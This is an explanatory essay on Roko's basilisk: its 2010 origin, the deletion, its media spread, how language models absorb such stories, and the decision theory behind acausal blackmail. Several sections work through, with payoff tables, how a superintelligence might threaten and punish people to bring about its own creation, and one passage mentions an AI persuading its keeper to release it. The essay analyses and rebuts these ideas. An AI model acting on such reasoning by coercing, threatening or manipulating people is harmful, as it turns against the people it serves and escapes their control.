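# Roko's Basilisk: How the Image of a Punishing Superintelligence Spread, and Whether AI Models Learn from It

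## The 2010 post and the question it raises about language models

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. Roko Mijic, who wrote under his first name, posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post within hours, and most people who know the story today learned it second or third hand. The original post was odder than the retellings and had a different purpose.

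### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong is a community blog that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members wrote about probability, the psychology of error, decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose) and the future of AI. Anyone with a few points from other members' votes could publish there, so publication didn't mean that other members agreed with a post.

Many of the regulars were also interested in the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had helped to found and that depended on donations. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The podcaster Shapira, in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, dates Roko's activity in this circle to 2008. RationalWiki, which is openly scornful of LessWrong but quotes the post at length, says in its article *Roko's basilisk* that he was a respected and prolific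 contributor and was working as an intern at the institute when he wrote the post.

The institute's concern was superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In a paper for the institute, Muehlhauser and Helm warned that an AI that improves its own design could become so powerful that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals, and that the result could be disastrous if those goals differed from ours. One remedy they considered was to give the AI our goals before it becomes too powerful to control, but this requires us to specify what we want, which is difficult.

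Yudkowsky (2004) offered an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. This goal is called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates it with Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't get him the diamond.

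CEV takes the same step for everyone at once. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did and weigh all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would then act to the extent that most people's improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky noted in the 2004 paper that his thinking had moved on within two days, though he judged the text still roughly right. Roko attacked CEV in 2010, when, according to RationalWiki, people on LessWrong were still discussing it as a live plan.

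### What Roko claimed

On 22 July, the day before the famous post, Roko published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". It was about people who believe that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else, want to donate accordingly, and then have to justify this to their families. The partners of some of the institute's donors had threatened to leave over how much of the couple's money was going to the cause. In the second post, Roko proposed a way out for such people and described the punishing AI as a further pressure on them.

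The wiki that LessWrong shares with the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research, reproduces the central passage of Roko's post. Roko imagined that AI advances to superintelligence and things go well, which he called a "positive singularity". He called the resulting superintelligent system a "singleton". He then raised the "ominous possibility" that this system had committed in advance to punish every potential donor who knew about existential risks (dangers that threaten humanity as a whole) but had given less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them.

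Roko argued that a well-meaning machine might do this because donors who foresaw the punishment would give more, and more money would make the good outcome more likely. RationalWiki adds that more than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them has a strong reason to want to exist sooner. The AI could influence a donor in 2010 without sending a message back in time, because the donor works out what the AI would do and acts on the conclusion. Roko based this link on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how agents should choose when others can predict them.

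In the fuller text that RationalWiki preserves, the "living hell" was for a large share of those already trying to help, "say, the least generous half", including a supporter of the institute who gave a fifth of their spare income. People who had ignored the problem could look forward to a world of fun and plenty, and anyone who had never heard of AI risk was also safe.

Roko then argued that a donor who had thought of this possibility, and perhaps given more because of it, was an even likelier target. Such a threat can work only on someone who is aware of it, and Roko thought a person who had followed the argument was better able to model the AI's reasoning. This step made the post look dangerous to read. He granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an ethic that adds up harms and benefits might accept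 the suffering of a few donors in order to save many lives.

Roko also anticipated the objection that nobody would take the idea seriously enough to act on it. He wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried about it "to the point of having terrible nightmares". This is a secondhand report about one unnamed person, so it is weak evidence, but the sentence has been widely repeated. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, an article for the science site IFLScience, wrongly attributes it to Yudkowsky, who had only quoted it at the top of his reply.

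Roko suggested escaping the punishment by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate any winnings. If every quantum possibility comes true in some branch of reality, some version of the buyer wins, and the commitment would count as having paid.

Most retellings leave out that the AI in this story is benevolent. It is the machine that the institute hoped somebody would build, one that pursues humanity's own best wishes, and it punishes people in order to save others. RationalWiki, though scornful, is clear about this, and so is Felton. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes an AI that becomes self-aware and all-powerful and might punish us for eternity, but doesn't mention a benevolent aim. West Coast Stat Views' July 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, reduces the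 story to a vengeful God who casts people into hell.

Roko's conclusion was also lost as the story spread. He offered the scenario as a reason against building an AI on the CEV plan. According to the Alignment Forum wiki, he argued that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values, because it would end up harming those values. A commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring the institute a mob than donations. Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and that the institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

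People usually tell Roko's argument backwards. He reasoned that if we build this kind of AI, it may punish its own supporters, and he rejected the plan because he found that consequence intolerable. In the popular version, they assume the AI will arrive and conclude that the listener should start helping. RationalWiki gives both readings. Its introduction presents the basilisk as a case for funding such an AI and likens it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is so much worse than a wasted life of piety. Much further down, the article says that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV.

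Roko is partly responsible for the confusion in later retellings. His post included a scheme for satisfying the AI's demand, and when a commenter asked whether he was really carrying it out, he answered "sure". He seems to have thought that the plan was bad, but that a prudent donor should protect himself as long as it remained in place.

### Where the name comes from

The basilisk of European legend is a reptile that kills with a glance, but Roko's readers had in mind a more recent one, from David Langford's short story "BLIT". In the story, fractal images destroy the mind of anyone who sees them, and a man named Robbo paints one on a wall as an act of terrorism. The British magazine *Interzone* printed the story in its September/October 1988 issue, according to Langford's site, Ansible.

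Langford told Liptak in *Author Spotlight* that the idea came from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter imagines a music recording whose vibrations shake the record player to pieces. Langford wondered whether pictures could do the same to human vision. Similar ideas appeared earlier, and Langford collected many of them in SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks*. One of the earliest, an 1889 tale by Ambrose Bierce, is about a story that kills its readers, which is closer to Roko's case than a picture is.

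LessWrong member jimrandomh drew the comparison with "BLIT" in a comment on the original post. For some months, people called the post "the Forbidden Post". According to RationalWiki, the phrase "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in early 2011, in the writing of another member, cousin_it.

At first, "basilisk" referred to the argument, which supposedly harmed people who learned of it. A related term is "information hazard", which means information, true or false, that can harm people when they learn it or pass it on. "Basilisk" is now also used for the AI. In the passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* that West Coast Stat Views repeats, "the Basilisk" is the machine that makes the threats.

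### How a language model learns from text

In 2010, people worried only about human readers. Companies have since built language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous quantities of text, including a great deal of the public web, where there are pages about the basilisk.

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It calculates these probabilities with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first.

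Pretraining is the first and largest stage of the work. The developers gather trillions of tokens from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, filter out some of the junk, and run the text through the model. At each position the training program looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and charges a penalty of −ln *p*. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on. For a whole text of *T* tokens, the quantity to bring down is the sum

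−ln *p*(*x*₁) − ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − … − ln *p*(*x*_T | *x*₁, …, *x*_T₋₁),

where each term is the penalty for one token given all the tokens before it. Nothing in this sum marks a passage as true, or as a joke, or as an example of how to behave.

When a web page on the basilisk explains what the future AI will do to people who knew about it and did nothing, the next word is probably "punish" or "torture". If a language model predicts "thank" there during training, its loss is high, and its parameters are adjusted to make "punish" slightly more likely after similar words. One page changes the parameters very little, but thousands of retellings change them in the same direction. The model need not store any of those pages word for word. Training changes how it tends to continue certain kinds of text, and it is hard to tell in advance how far that change will reach beyond pages about the basilisk.

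A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it is not yet good at conversation. If it receives the opening of a recipe, it writes the rest of the recipe. If it receives a scene in which a ship's computer quietly locks the doors, it continues the scene with more menace. If it receives a plain question, it may write five more questions, as if the text came from an exam paper.

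Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers typically start by training the model to predict good answers in example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reward usefulness, honesty, refusing to help with a crime, or correctly solving a math problem. Some developers also train the model on written statements of the character they want it to have. Post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. It changes which tendencies appear in the model's answers and adds new ones.

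The resulting character is a persona, a term for any character that a language model can produce with a consistent voice, opinions and habits, such as a pirate or a sarcastic robot. Pretraining supplies material for a vast number of personas because human writing is full of people talking. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the one that users normally meet, but the model can still produce others. A user can request one through role-play, and occasionally a long or unusual conversation brings one out without anyone asking for it. "Persona" refers to a pattern in what the model writes, whether or not there is any experience behind it.

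The assistant differs from these other characters because its developers train it to describe itself as an AI. Pretraining text about AIs might therefore affect how it acts in a way that text about pirates does not. The text about AIs ranges from technical manuals to robot films, and it includes Roko's story about an AI that treats people according to what they did for it. Writers have repeated that story for sixteen years.

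Any capable chatbot can describe the basilisk when asked, so models clearly learn about it. It is harder to say whether being trained on this famous and often repeated description of a punishing AI makes a model more likely to threaten or punish people in conversations where nobody has mentioned the basilisk. If it does, the effect may still be too small to notice beside the influence of the rest of the training data.

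## How a deleted forum post became famous

Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 24 July 2010, the day after the post went up, and his reply became at least as well known as the post. "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," he wrote, and continued in capital letters. The Alignment Forum wiki reproduces the full comment, in which he argues that a distant AI gains from carrying out a threat only if its victim has thought about the AI in enough detail for the threat to work. He concludes that people should avoid thinking about such blackmailers in detail, ignore their threats, and accept only bargains that benefit both sides.

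Yudkowsky announced that he was banning the post because it might give people horrible nightmares and might give some future superintelligence a motive to blackmail anyone foolish enough to dwell on it. He added that he doubted anyone that foolish knew enough to bring this about, and that he wasn't sure he knew enough himself.

People who quote him tend to leave out the doubt. They remember a line that comes a little later: "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought." The Conversation quoted the insult and that line in 2018 but left out everything between them.

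According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and the whole discussion under it within four hours. In a notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He argued that this alone would justify removing it, even if nothing in it were true, "which is hopefully the case". He asked members to drop the subject and warned that he would ban any further comments on it.

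Roko left the site and deleted everything else he had written there. For the next five years, moderators periodically removed talk of the basilisk from LessWrong, and some pages filled up with "comment deleted" markers. Members who wanted to discuss it wrote contorted posts that never named it. In late 2010 one of them, called waitingforgodel, tried unsuccessfully to pressure Yudkowsky into ending the censorship. Each time the moderators censored a post, this member would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting some harmful regulation passed, and so make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely.

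Yudkowsky did not explain himself at length until August 2014, on Reddit, after other people had spent four years offering their own explanations. He wrote that he had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture whoever thought of it, promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky had never believed that an AI built on CEV would do what Roko described. But he was afraid that "some unknown variant" might work, and since nobody would benefit from reading about any of the variants, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He compared Roko to the vandals in Langford's story, who spray the deadly image on walls, which he considered a rotten thing to do to passers-by regardless of how likely the image is to work.

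This mostly fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010, although he didn't mention variants then. He told bystanders that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Anyone who read that in July 2010 could reasonably have concluded that he thought Roko's own scenario might come true. Yudkowsky acknowledged this on Reddit, where he said one of his errors was not making clear that yelling at Roko didn't mean agreeing with him. RationalWiki also quotes him calling the removal "a huge mistake".

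His critics mainly complain that he also removed the arguments against the post. The comments under it contained extensive refutations, and later discussions that the moderators deleted were also full of counterarguments. Readers who were frightened by the idea could no longer find the answers on the one site where people had worked them out, and outsiders could not see that most members had rejected Roko's argument. "And thus a legend was born," wrote Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong member, who complained that the site had hidden the topic when it could have openly discussed whether the threat made sense.

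### From RationalWiki to Slate

Volunteers at RationalWiki were the first outsiders to take up the story. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to the site's article on LessWrong, describing an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky was suppressing it for everyone's sanity. "Yes they really do believe that," wrote the editor, who had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments.

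Frightened LessWrong readers then began emailing RationalWiki's editors, because theirs was almost the only site discussing the subject. The editors responded with a separate article in which they make fun of LessWrong and, in a long section near the end, try to reassure worried readers. For several years, most of what journalists and bloggers knew about the affair came from this page. Scholars relied on it too. When the anthropologist Beth Singler wrote about the basilisk as a kind of unofficial religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), she had to cite RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post because LessWrong no longer had one.

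The audience grew slowly at first. When Nitasha Tiku wrote about New York's futurists for the technology site BetaBeat in July 2012, rationalists were still reluctant to say the name aloud. Searches for "Roko's basilisk" appeared on Google Trends only towards the end of that year. In February 2013 the novelist Charles Stross published a blog post called "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU", which took the story to science fiction readers. That week one of them, Jay Rishel, told Stross on Twitter that it was like a grown-up version of The Game, an old internet joke in which you lose whenever you remember that you are playing. Rishel had retweeted it so that his friends would lose too.

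Yudkowsky rejoined the conversation at about this time by opening an "uncensored" thread on Reddit rather than on his own site. He tried to replace the name "Roko's Basilisk" with an obscene one he had come up with, but it didn't catch on.

On 15 June 2014 the basilisk reached MetaFilter, a site where members share things they find on the web. The post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), consisted largely of RationalWiki's text, followed by a mock apology to anyone who had just learned of the basilisk and might now face eternal torture.

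A month later, on 17 July, the online magazine Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", an article by its technology columnist David Auerbach. It was the first account for general readers, and it opened with a warning that reading on might be dangerous. Auerbach explained that the idea threatens only people who already accept several other ideas, including timeless decision theory, then asserted that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above". According to the Alignment Forum wiki, neither Slate nor anyone who repeated the claim has offered evidence for it apart from the moderation itself. That objection seems fair, although the ban also made it hard to collect evidence on either side.

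Within three days Yudkowsky was arguing about the basilisk in the comments of Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog. In August, Business Insider published a cheerful version of the story, with the moral that readers had better help the robots. In November, xkcd, a webcomic popular with programmers, mentioned the basilisk in comic number 1450, but only in the text that appears when a reader holds the cursor over the drawing. The comic itself is about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an imprisoned AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it.

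LessWrong members discussed the comic despite the ban. Yudkowsky joked that future superintelligences would condemn people who talked about Roko's basilisk to an eternity of forum posts about it. He also wrote twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki, although nobody had mentioned it. Another member, Alexander Wales, told him that this was not the best way to limit the damage.

### Grimes, Musk and television

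LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and put up a wiki page about the affair. Three weeks later, on 26 October, the Canadian musician Grimes released the video for "Flesh Without Blood". *Roko's Basilisk*, an entry in Know Your Meme's catalogue of internet jokes, records that she plays a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video. Grimes told the music site Fuse that the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but is also a bit like Marie Antoinette. The name is a pun on rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France, and Grimes later said that three years passed before she met someone who got it.

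Meanwhile, the story had also become popular with people who enjoy frightening stories. In December 2015 the YouTube channel Countdown Central included it in a video of the ten scariest theories known to man. Lucia (2017), in *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*, classified it as an "Information Hazard" on a website of strange and unsettling tales, and warned that reading on could bring an endless cycle of existential nightmares. Novelists and games writers used it too. Andrew Hickey, once a quiet member of LessWrong, set his murder mystery *The Basilisk Murders* (2017) at a convention of people who fear something very like it.

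Two events in the spring of 2018 brought Roko's Basilisk to a much larger audience. In April, in the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle agreed to work on a new AI because he believed the "digital overlords" of the future would punish anyone who hadn't helped. On April 23, the entertainment site The Wrap told viewers in a fact check that the thought experiment was real, "and Horrifying".

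Two weeks later, on 7 May, the gossip site Page Six reported how Grimes had met Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had thought of a joke about a "Rococo Basilisk", looked it up online, and found that Grimes had already made it. On the day of the report, he tweeted "Rococo basilisk", and the couple appeared together at the Met Gala, a celebrity ball in New York. Reporters covering the romance had to explain the joke, which meant explaining the basilisk. Vice ran an explainer the next day, and The Conversation, which publishes academics for a general audience, followed within weeks. By coincidence, Roko's original post had mentioned Musk.

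In November 2018, Grimes released "We Appreciate Power", a song praising a coming AI ruler. Its press release promised listeners that future AI overlords would see they had supported the message. Know Your Meme created its entry on the basilisk two days later.

RationalWiki keeps a long list of such appearances, but the list is a poor guide to how far Roko's idea spread, because some items merely resemble it. An issue of the comic *Magnus: Robot Fighter* and a character called Roko Basilisk in the webcomic *Questionable Content* refer to it openly. But the list also includes *Surface Detail*, a novel by Iain M. Banks in which a society tortures copies of dead people's minds to make the living behave, and RationalWiki gives no evidence that Banks had heard of Roko. Charlie Brooker's television series *Black Mirror* featured tormented digital copies of people for years before its 2025 episode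 "Plaything" referred to the basilisk.

### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people became curious about the folklore of AI. In March 2023 Know Your Meme published *What Is The 'Waluigi Effect,' 'Roko's Basilisk,' 'Paperclip Maximizer' And 'Shoggoth'?* (2023), a guide for people who kept seeing these terms in jokes about chatbots. It covered the basilisk, by then nearly thirteen years old, alongside much newer jokes.

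The basilisk drew attention again in September 2025, when videos of Rocco Bassilico began to circulate. Bassilico is an executive at the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica and works on the AI glasses that Ray-Ban makes with Meta. Users of X, formerly Twitter, were amazed that a man whose name sounds like "Roko's Basilisk" was working on AI that people wear on their faces. Know Your Meme published a second guide, *Why Are People Freaking Out About 'Rocco Bassilico'* (2025), which introduces the basilisk as big tech's "spooky campfire ghost story".

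Other writers were using the name as an insult. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) applies it to the technology investor Peter Thiel and his peers, whom the blog accuses of a cult-like faith that funding enough AI research will turn them into digital gods. In July 2026, West Coast Stat Views shared a commentary by Carl Brown, of the channel Internet of Bugs, who called the belief unhinged. None of these criticisms depended on evidence that Thiel or anyone else had accepted Roko's argument.

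The columnist Albert Burneko took the insult furthest, in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (9 September 2026). Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic had just warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. Burneko objected to people who issue such warnings and keep building the technology. In his view, they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to develop it. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, which leads people to treat one imagined future as settled and stop deciding for themselves. His complaint applies to the popular version of the story, but Roko himself argued in 2010 that people should decide not to build the machine.

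Video makers still presented the basilisk as a horror story. On 13 March 2026, a half-hour episode called "Roko's Basilisk: The Forbidden Thought Experiment" appeared on YouTube. According to TheTVDB's listing, it also covers "the cult it inspired" and six deaths. This is a reference to the Zizians, a violent group that formed on the edges of the rationalist community.

### How many people it reached

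Nobody knows how many people read Roko's post in the hours before it was deleted. No audience figures are available for the articles in Slate and Business Insider, and TheTVDB lists the length of the 2026 YouTube episode but not its views. Google Trends shows when interest in a phrase rises or falls but does not give the number of searches. The few usable counts come from Know Your Meme.

| Period | What was counted | Figure |
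|---|---|---|
| 28–30 November 2018 | Views of Grimes's video "We Appreciate Power" | more than 400,000 |
| 30 November 2018 to November 2025 | Views of Know Your Meme's entry on the basilisk | 38,284 |
| 9 March 2023 to November 2025 | Views of its guide to four AI meme terms | 8,441 |
| 18–19 September 2025 | Likes for the most popular joke about Rocco Bassilico | more than 10,000 |
| 18–19 September 2025 | Likes for a second joke about him | more than 3,000 |

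The largest number, Grimes's, is the least informative, because her fans came for a new song and its lyrics never mention the basilisk by name. The entry's 38,284 views over seven years average only about fifteen a day.

More than 10,000 people liked the joke about Bassilico within a day, though it is funny only to somebody who already knows the name. Grimes had waited three years for one person to get much the same pun. So by 2025 a fair number of people recognised the basilisk without explanation, at least among X users who follow technology. Nobody has measured how many others do.

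### Why people passed it on

The warning did much to make the post famous. Most scary stories are about other people, but this one is about whoever hears it and takes effect once they understand it, which makes reading it a dare. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, written by a science journalist for a group blog, quotes Yudkowsky's deletion notice, followed by the usual reaction: "Intrigued? Yeah, me too." IFLScience's headline used the same lure, presenting the basilisk as a banned thought experiment that readers might regret reading about.

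Once a person has taken the dare, the obvious next step is to inflict it on someone else. The Alignment Forum wiki compares this to tricking friends into opening shocking links, or passing on the horror stories known as creepypasta. Neither person has to believe the story. Rishel, who wanted his friends to lose The Game, and the MetaFilter member who apologised for endangering everybody were plainly enjoying themselves. Someone who found the story through a video by the science presenter Kyle Hill posted it to a discussion forum, where another user joined in the fun by reproaching them for choosing to spread it.

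The story also spread more easily because it had become so short. Readers of Roko's 2010 post needed some knowledge of CEV, timeless decision theory and the many-worlds view of quantum physics, and had to follow a scheme involving a lottery ticket. RationalWiki describes the post he published the day before as almost incomprehensible to a casual reader. In the popular version, a future AI will punish everyone who knew it was coming and didn't help. Gilfoyle explains this in a single sentence of dialogue. The short version leaves out both Roko's reasons and his conclusion, which a television audience didn't need.

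The story also spread because people enjoyed laughing at those involved. RationalWiki observes that journalists writing about LessWrong came to rely on the basilisk to fill space. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) calls it "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts in general. Mentioning that the founder of a group of self-declared rationalists once shouted in capitals about a future AI is an easier way to make the group look ridiculous than spending a page on its views about probability. The Alignment Forum wiki concedes that LessWrong had made this easy, since several of its favourite ideas were already strange and the basilisk combined them into something stranger.

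### Whether the ban made it famous

The usual explanation for the basilisk's fame is the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. The term comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over an aerial photograph of her house and made the photograph famous. RationalWiki and many later accounts credit the effect with spreading the basilisk. According to the blurb for the 2026 YouTube episode, deleting the post "only made it spread faster".

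The dates don't support that last claim. In Streisand's case, public attention came soon after the news of her lawsuit. Yudkowsky deleted the post in July 2010, and for two years hardly anyone outside a small circle seems to have noticed. Few people searched Google for the name until late 2012. Slate's article came four years after the deletion, *Silicon Valley* and the Musk story nearly eight years after it, and the jokes about Bassilico more than fifteen. LessWrong had lifted the ban by the time Grimes made her video. The biggest waves of attention in 2018 and 2025 came from a television script, a celebrity romance and two puns, none of which depended on continued suppression.

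Yet the ban kept the idea alive through the years when few people cared about it. Otherwise, Grimes might have had nothing to make a pun about. RationalWiki points out that LessWrong members posted plenty of silly extrapolations from the site's favourite ideas, and that other members voted almost all of them down and forgot them. Without the ban, Roko's post would probably have been forgotten too. RationalWiki wrote its article because the ban left frightened readers with nowhere else to turn, and MetaFilter and many others drew on that article.

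Nearly every retelling mentions the deletion, because a thought experiment that somebody tried to hide makes a better story than one that people discussed and rejected. Some retellings get details wrong. IFLScience, for example, describes the basilisk as "briefly banned", but the ban lasted more than five years.

Censorship alone may not explain the post's fame, since moderators delete posts every day and few attract attention. This deletion was different because it followed a comment in which the founder of a site devoted to calm reasoning lost his temper and told his readers that they must not think about something. If he had removed the post without comment, journalists would have had much less to quote. The Alignment Forum wiki cites a paper on information hazards, which advises that the best response is often no response, to avoid advertising the danger. The wiki also warns against drawing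 strong conclusions from the basilisk, which is a single and very unusual case. Nobody can test what would have happened if he had reacted more quietly in July 2010, and the many deleted posts that stayed obscure are hard to find and compare.

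## Whether the threat could work

For Roko's threat to work, an AI has to affect what people do before it exists. Roko drew on the idea from decision theory that two agents can coordinate without contact if each can work out what the other will do. Philosophers had been arguing about similar puzzles for forty years.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy in the next room

The best known of these puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take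 only that box, and otherwise put nothing in it.

Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent should do whatever will cause the best result. The money is already in box B or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Whatever the chance that box B is full, taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000. So the causal agent takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000.

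People who take only box B usually leave with $1 million. If the agent treats the prediction as varying with the choice, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

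The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty with two players. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent reasons that her choice can't affect her twin's and that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. If they had noticed that they were certain to make the same choice, they would have compared $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperated.

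### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory, or TDT, to cooperate with the twin and win Newcomb's million. Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives a compact formal account. Causal agents and TDT agents both pick the action *a* with the highest expected value,

Σ U(*o* | *a*) × P(*o* | *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U is how good an outcome is, and P is how likely it is given the action. They differ over how to work out P.

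Altair explains the difference with two calculating machines. Mayan engineers build one from cords and pegs, and mapmakers in Song dynasty China build another from an abacus. Neither group has heard of the other, but both happen to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. Anyone who reads the third digit of the answer on the Chinese machine also knows the third digit on the Mayan one, although neither machine affects the other. TDT represents this by adding the abstract answer to the causal diagram, with an arrow to each machine.

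A TDT agent treats its own decision as an answer of this sort. It chooses as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere the same reasoning takes place, including in a twin's head or in an accurate prediction, which is why it cooperates with its twin.

Altair shows that a TDT agent still defects against a player who always cooperates, because that player will cooperate whatever the agent decides. The agent also ignores correlations that don't come from anyone reasoning about it. Suppose a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. Giving up cats won't cure anybody, so a TDT agent who likes cats doesn't give them up.

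### From cooperation to blackmail

If two agents can predict each other well enough, each might do something the other wants, expecting the other to do the same. LessWrong members call this acausal trade, since no message or physical influence has to pass between the agents. They might be on different planets or live centuries apart.

The same mechanism seems to permit threats. In "acausal blackmail", the victim gives in because she predicts the threat, so the blackmailer never has to deliver it. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong wrote about it on LessWrong in March 2010, four months before Roko's post, and presented it as an implication of TDT as Yudkowsky had described it at a workshop.

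Suppose Alice has read the complete source code of Bob, a program that will run long after her death. If she leaves him a large sum of money, the code will make him do things she would like; otherwise, it will make him do things she would hate. If she is sure that Bob will run one day, she has a reason to leave him the money, even though he doesn't exist yet and has never contacted her.

Whether the threat works depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory, he will see that Alice has already chosen and that punishing her would achieve nothing. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows TDT, he can recognise that Alice in effect had a copy of his reasoning in her head when she chose. His decision to punish and her decision to pay are then linked, like the twins' moves in the prisoner's dilemma. In Roko's post, the AI was in Bob's position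 and the institute's donors were in Alice's.

Mitchell Porter, the LessWrong member who complained about the ban, offered a sillier version. Egbert, an evil AI, will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New York buys the complete works of the science fiction writer Robert Sheckley. The two never meet. Tom has imagined an AI with exactly Egbert's obsessions, Egbert has chosen to simulate someone exactly like Tom, and Tom takes his daydream seriously enough to buy the books.

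### What the AI would gain

The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose the AI gains 100 from being created earlier and loses 1 by punishing one person. A person has a 10% chance of helping without a threat and a 30% chance if she fears punishment. The extra 20 percentage points are worth 20 to the AI on average. It must punish her in the 70% of cases where she still doesn't help, an average loss of 0.7, so its net gain is 19.3.

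| Person | What the AI does | Chance that she helps | Gain from the threat | Cost of punishing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the threat | Punishes if she doesn't help | 30% | 20 | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| Fears the threat | Bluffs | 30% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Never yields to threats | Punishes if she doesn't help | 10% | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Never yields to threats | Nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

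The top row shows Roko's argument at its strongest. If the AI can choose its policy as though the person were watching, it gains more than it loses by punishing her.

The numbers are based on the assumption that one person's help makes a large difference, which favors Roko's argument. The novelist Charles Stross objected that if an AI improves itself through many generations, people alive today have only a remote part in producing it. He compared blaming them for the delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. If one person's help is worth only 1 to the AI, it gains 0.2 from the threat and loses 0.7, so the threat isn't worth making. Threatening thousands of donors wouldn't change this, because the AI's losses from punishing them would grow at the same rate as its gains.

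### Following through

Once the AI exists, the person has already either helped or not, so with each punishment the AI loses 1 and gains nothing. On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, and it is the first objection most readers think of.

For a causal agent, the objection that punishment can't change the past is decisive. But a causal agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and doesn't get the million dollars. Anyone who thinks it should have taken one box can't dismiss the basilisk for that reason alone. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most challenges to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, including his own theory, also challenge this obvious reason why the basilisk would fail.

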